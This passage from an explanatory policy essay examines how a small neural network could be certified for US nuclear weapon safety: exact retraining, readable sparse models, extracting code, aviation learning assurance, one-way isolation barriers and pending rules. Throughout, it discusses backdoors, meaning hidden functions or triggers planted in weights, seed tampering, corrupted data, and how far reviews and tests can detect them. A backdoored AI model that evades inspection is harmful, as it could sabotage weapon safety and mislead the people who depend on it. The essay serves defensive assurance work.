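To get the same bits, reviewers need the same data in the same order, the same starting weights and the same software versions. They also need the same order of arithmetic, because computers round. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of small units, and it can combine their results in a different order on each run. Different processor models may also split the work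 differently.

Developers can prevent this variation, but training may take longer. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2021) that forcing graphics processors to work in a repeatable way could increase training time by as much as 746 per cent. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh reproduced training exactly on three different models of graphics processor. Their method calculates with extra precision, rounds the results and records the rounding decisions that could go either way. It worked on an image classifier and on the 117-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2. The 145-number network doesn't need these methods, because one processor core can train it in seconds, always doing the calculations in the same order. The Air Force could therefore demand that training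 be repeated exactly for small networks.

Repeating the training exactly shows where the weights came from, but not what they do. Reviewers who recompile C code already know the operations the source specifies. Reviewers who have read 10,000 labelled pulses know the right answers for those pulses, but must still find out how the network treats all the others. With 12 bits per reading, there are about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible pulses.

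Reviewers should also choose the seed, the number from which the training software generates its random numbers, to prevent the tampering with random numbers that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues described. They should choose it only after the developer has handed over the data and training software, because a developer who knew the seed beforehand could adjust the data to suit it.

### Networks trained to be readable

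A developer might avoid these problems by training a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that simple models are often as accurate as complicated ones when the inputs already have clear meanings. One of her example models uses three rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as a proprietary scoring system widely used in American courts.

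Programmers can write a set of rules like this directly in C as a few comparisons. Reviewers can trace each rule to a requirement, and a coverage tool will show any that never apply. For the switch, training might produce a rule that compares the length of the pulse with 50 milliseconds. Reviewers can then judge the rule as though a programmer had written it, without repeating the training.

Images, sound and language are harder, because a single pixel or letter means little by itself. For language, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to simplify the network itself. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), they trained small language models on computer code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then chose simple tasks and removed every part of the network that each task did not need.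 What remained was about 16 times smaller than what remained in ordinary networks with similar prediction errors.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers could follow the whole procedure. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. A reviewer could trace a requirement about quotation marks to these few parts, as the Air Force's tracing rule requires.

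This is the most direct evidence that training can produce weights a reviewer can read, but it covers only the tasks the researchers chose. They found each small circuit by keeping only the parts of the network needed for examples of a known task. Nobody can choose examples of a hidden function without already suspecting it, and its mechanism could be in the parts they removed. To rule out a hidden function, a reviewer would have to explain every nonzero weight in the full network. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Checking ten million weights at ten seconds each would take one person, working eight hours a day, more than nine years.

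Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of similar ability. That would prevent their use in a large language model, but hardly matters for a small component. If training left only ten nonzero numbers in the switch classifier, a reviewer might find that it adds up a few readings and compares the total with a limit.

### Turning the network into ordinary code

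Another possibility is to extract a program from the network and certify that program instead. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that automates the extraction. The system trains a small network on a task, simplifies it, and looks for whole numbers or bits in its internal activity. It then searches for formulas that connect them and writes the result in Python. It produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks, such as adding binary numbers.

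Extraction has an important safety advantage because reviewers never have to trust the network. They review the extracted code, and the weapon system runs that same code. The code may perform worse if it differs from the network, but a hidden function in the network either disappears during extraction or ends up in code that reviewers can read.

The extracted program can also be easier to verify. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained decision trees to imitate networks that controlled simple systems. The trees performed as well as the networks, and the researchers proved that the tree for a toy version of the video game Pong never loses.

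But a program is not readable just because it is code. Someone could rewrite the switch classifier exactly as a set of "if" statements, one for each of its 256 combinations of active units. Each statement would need 16 weights and an offset, so the classifier's 145 numbers would become 4,352. Extraction helps only when the network has learned something that a short program can express, and a programmer could often have written such a program directly. Developers most need networks for tasks like recognising a vehicle in a photograph, for which nobody has a short program.

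### Learning assurance in civil aviation

Aviation regulators have a similar problem, because the usual standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, also expects developers to trace code to requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out an alternative, called learning assurance, in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning applications that assist or work with people. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. ARP6983/ED-324, a joint project of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, takes a similar approach and focuses on models that finish learning before they enter service.

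Learning assurance moves much of the evidence from the code to the data and the training process. The developer first defines the conditions in which the system will operate, then shows that the data represent them. The developer uses separate data for training and for the final test. The developer must also show that the model performs well on new inputs, tolerates small disturbances and behaves the same way on the aircraft's hardware as it did after training.

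For the switch classifier, a developer could link the 50-millisecond requirement to recordings of pulses just above and just below the limit, and to separate recordings for the final test. Reviewers would learn more from this than from a link between every requirement and one function, because they would know which evidence supports each requirement and could ask for more where there is too little.

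US nuclear policy does not rule out evidence that falls short of certainty. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an unwanted event, without absolute assurance. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) also states that nobody can guarantee absolute prevention.

But the Department of Energy requires that, under normal conditions and before a weapon receives the inputs that enable it, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. This limit applies to a whole weapon, so no single component has to meet it alone. Still, demonstrating an error rate that low by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about three billion independent trials without an error. The small network could process that many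 pulses in 35 days at 1,000 per second, but recording three billion realistic pulses would be much harder.

The possibility of sabotage is a more fundamental objection. EASA asks developers to consider security threats such as corrupted training data, but even three billion successful trials would not expose a trigger that never occurs in the test conditions. Learning assurance is therefore closer to the Air Force's less demanding review, which assumes that faults are unintentional, than to an NSCCA. It could supplement the search for sabotage but not replace it.

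### Keeping the network away from Critical Signals

The most practical option under the existing rules may be to use the network only where it cannot affect a Critical Signal. The Department of the Air Force describes a suitable barrier between critical software and outside software that developers update frequently. The critical software must accept no input from the outside software and may send it only status information, over a physically one-way connection. The two must not share memory, and the outside software must be unable to decrypt Critical Signals. Once an independent team has reviewed the barrier, developers can update the outside software without a new certification each time.

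A designer could put a network behind the same barrier. The network could, for example, use status data to predict when a part will need replacing, and a hidden function in its weights would have no route to the launch controls. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists predictive maintenance and operational planning among the potential benefits of AI in nuclear forces.

Some uses would still need a review. The Air Force's guidelines would call for an NSCCA if a network that recognises intruders on camera were solely responsible for a weapon system's security, and for the less demanding review if a guard were also involved. In both cases, the guidelines exempt systems that the National Security Agency or another approved government agency has certified.

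A network might also be placed closer to the weapon if it could only block a signal. The Air Force already makes a similar exception for some navigation information. The component that supplies the information may not need a separate safety review if the information can only prevent a launch or release and isn't used to validate the target. Wrongly blocking a signal generally makes the weapon less reliable rather than less safe, but a saboteur may want an unreliable weapon. The Department of Energy treats "denial of authorized use" as a form of subversion that its own programme must prevent. Other software must also keep the weapon safe if the network fails to block a signal when it should.

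The barrier cannot stop a network from influencing people. A Critical Signal normally begins with an authorised person's decision, and the Department of the Air Force does not regulate what persuaded that person. For example, it exempts aircraft mission-planning software on the grounds that an operator establishes human intent by entering the target data. A network in that software could suggest a wrong target without sending anything to the weapon.

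This objection is important because AI may be used in such roles first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* expects the United States to start with early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. One danger is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a computer's advice too readily. If a network falsely reports an attack, a mistaken launch could follow even if every later signal is properly authorised and all the critical code works as intended.

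### The unfinished revision of the rules

The Air Force has been revising its manual while these questions remain open. Segura reports that more than 80 weapons safety experts met for three days to rewrite it. They wanted to give developers more flexibility and keep up with emerging technology, but Segura does not mention machine learning. According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), the meeting took place in June 2025 and the new manual was expected later that year. In July 2026, however, the official copy was still the 2022 text.

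Other official documents do not fill the gap. The Department of the Air Force's January 2026 policy directive, *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety*, mainly updates references and does not mention machine learning. The Department of Defense requires all software to be certified before nuclear operations, but it discusses emerging technologies mainly as threats to assess and gives no criteria for trained models as components of a weapon system.

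However, the Department of Defense changed one of its four safety standards for nuclear weapons in a way that could affect trained weights. The older version, which the Air Force manual still uses, calls for adequate security. The new version calls for measures to prevent unauthorised access or actions "by physical or digital means", and the definition of digital means includes any mechanism that processes or stores data. Changes to the standards take effect only after the armed services revise their own rules, so the delay in revising the manual may also be delaying this change.

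In August 2026, the Department of Energy, which is responsible for designing the warheads, updated its own requirements. They include "digital assurance", which means protecting digital technology from sabotage as well as making sure it works. The examples of digital technology include software, memory and custom chips. Weights are not listed, but the list is open-ended. The definition also covers digital technology used to design, produce or test weapons, so it could apply to a neural network that is never part of a weapon.

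Congress has focused on who makes decisions, not on how to inspect a network. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* summarises a provision of the 2025 defence act, which is in force. The provision states that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards and that the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons should still require positive human actions. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes it as covering "the functionality of weapons systems" and the validation of orders. The provision sets out a principle but contains no test that a developer could apply to the proposed switch classifier.

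The Senate Armed Services Committee approved more specific language in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits a ban on AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the act, but the Senate's version had passed only the committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

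The committee's draft also sets criteria for verifying and testing autonomous weapons and military AI. Systems would have to let people intervene, include a fail-safe that allows manual control, and keep records of "target selection data and logic". A developer can easily log a network's inputs and outputs, but recording the network's logic in a form a reviewer can follow would require the same kind of explanation as the Air Force's rule on intelligible source code. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to ensure the systems work against opponents who adapt, but the Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.
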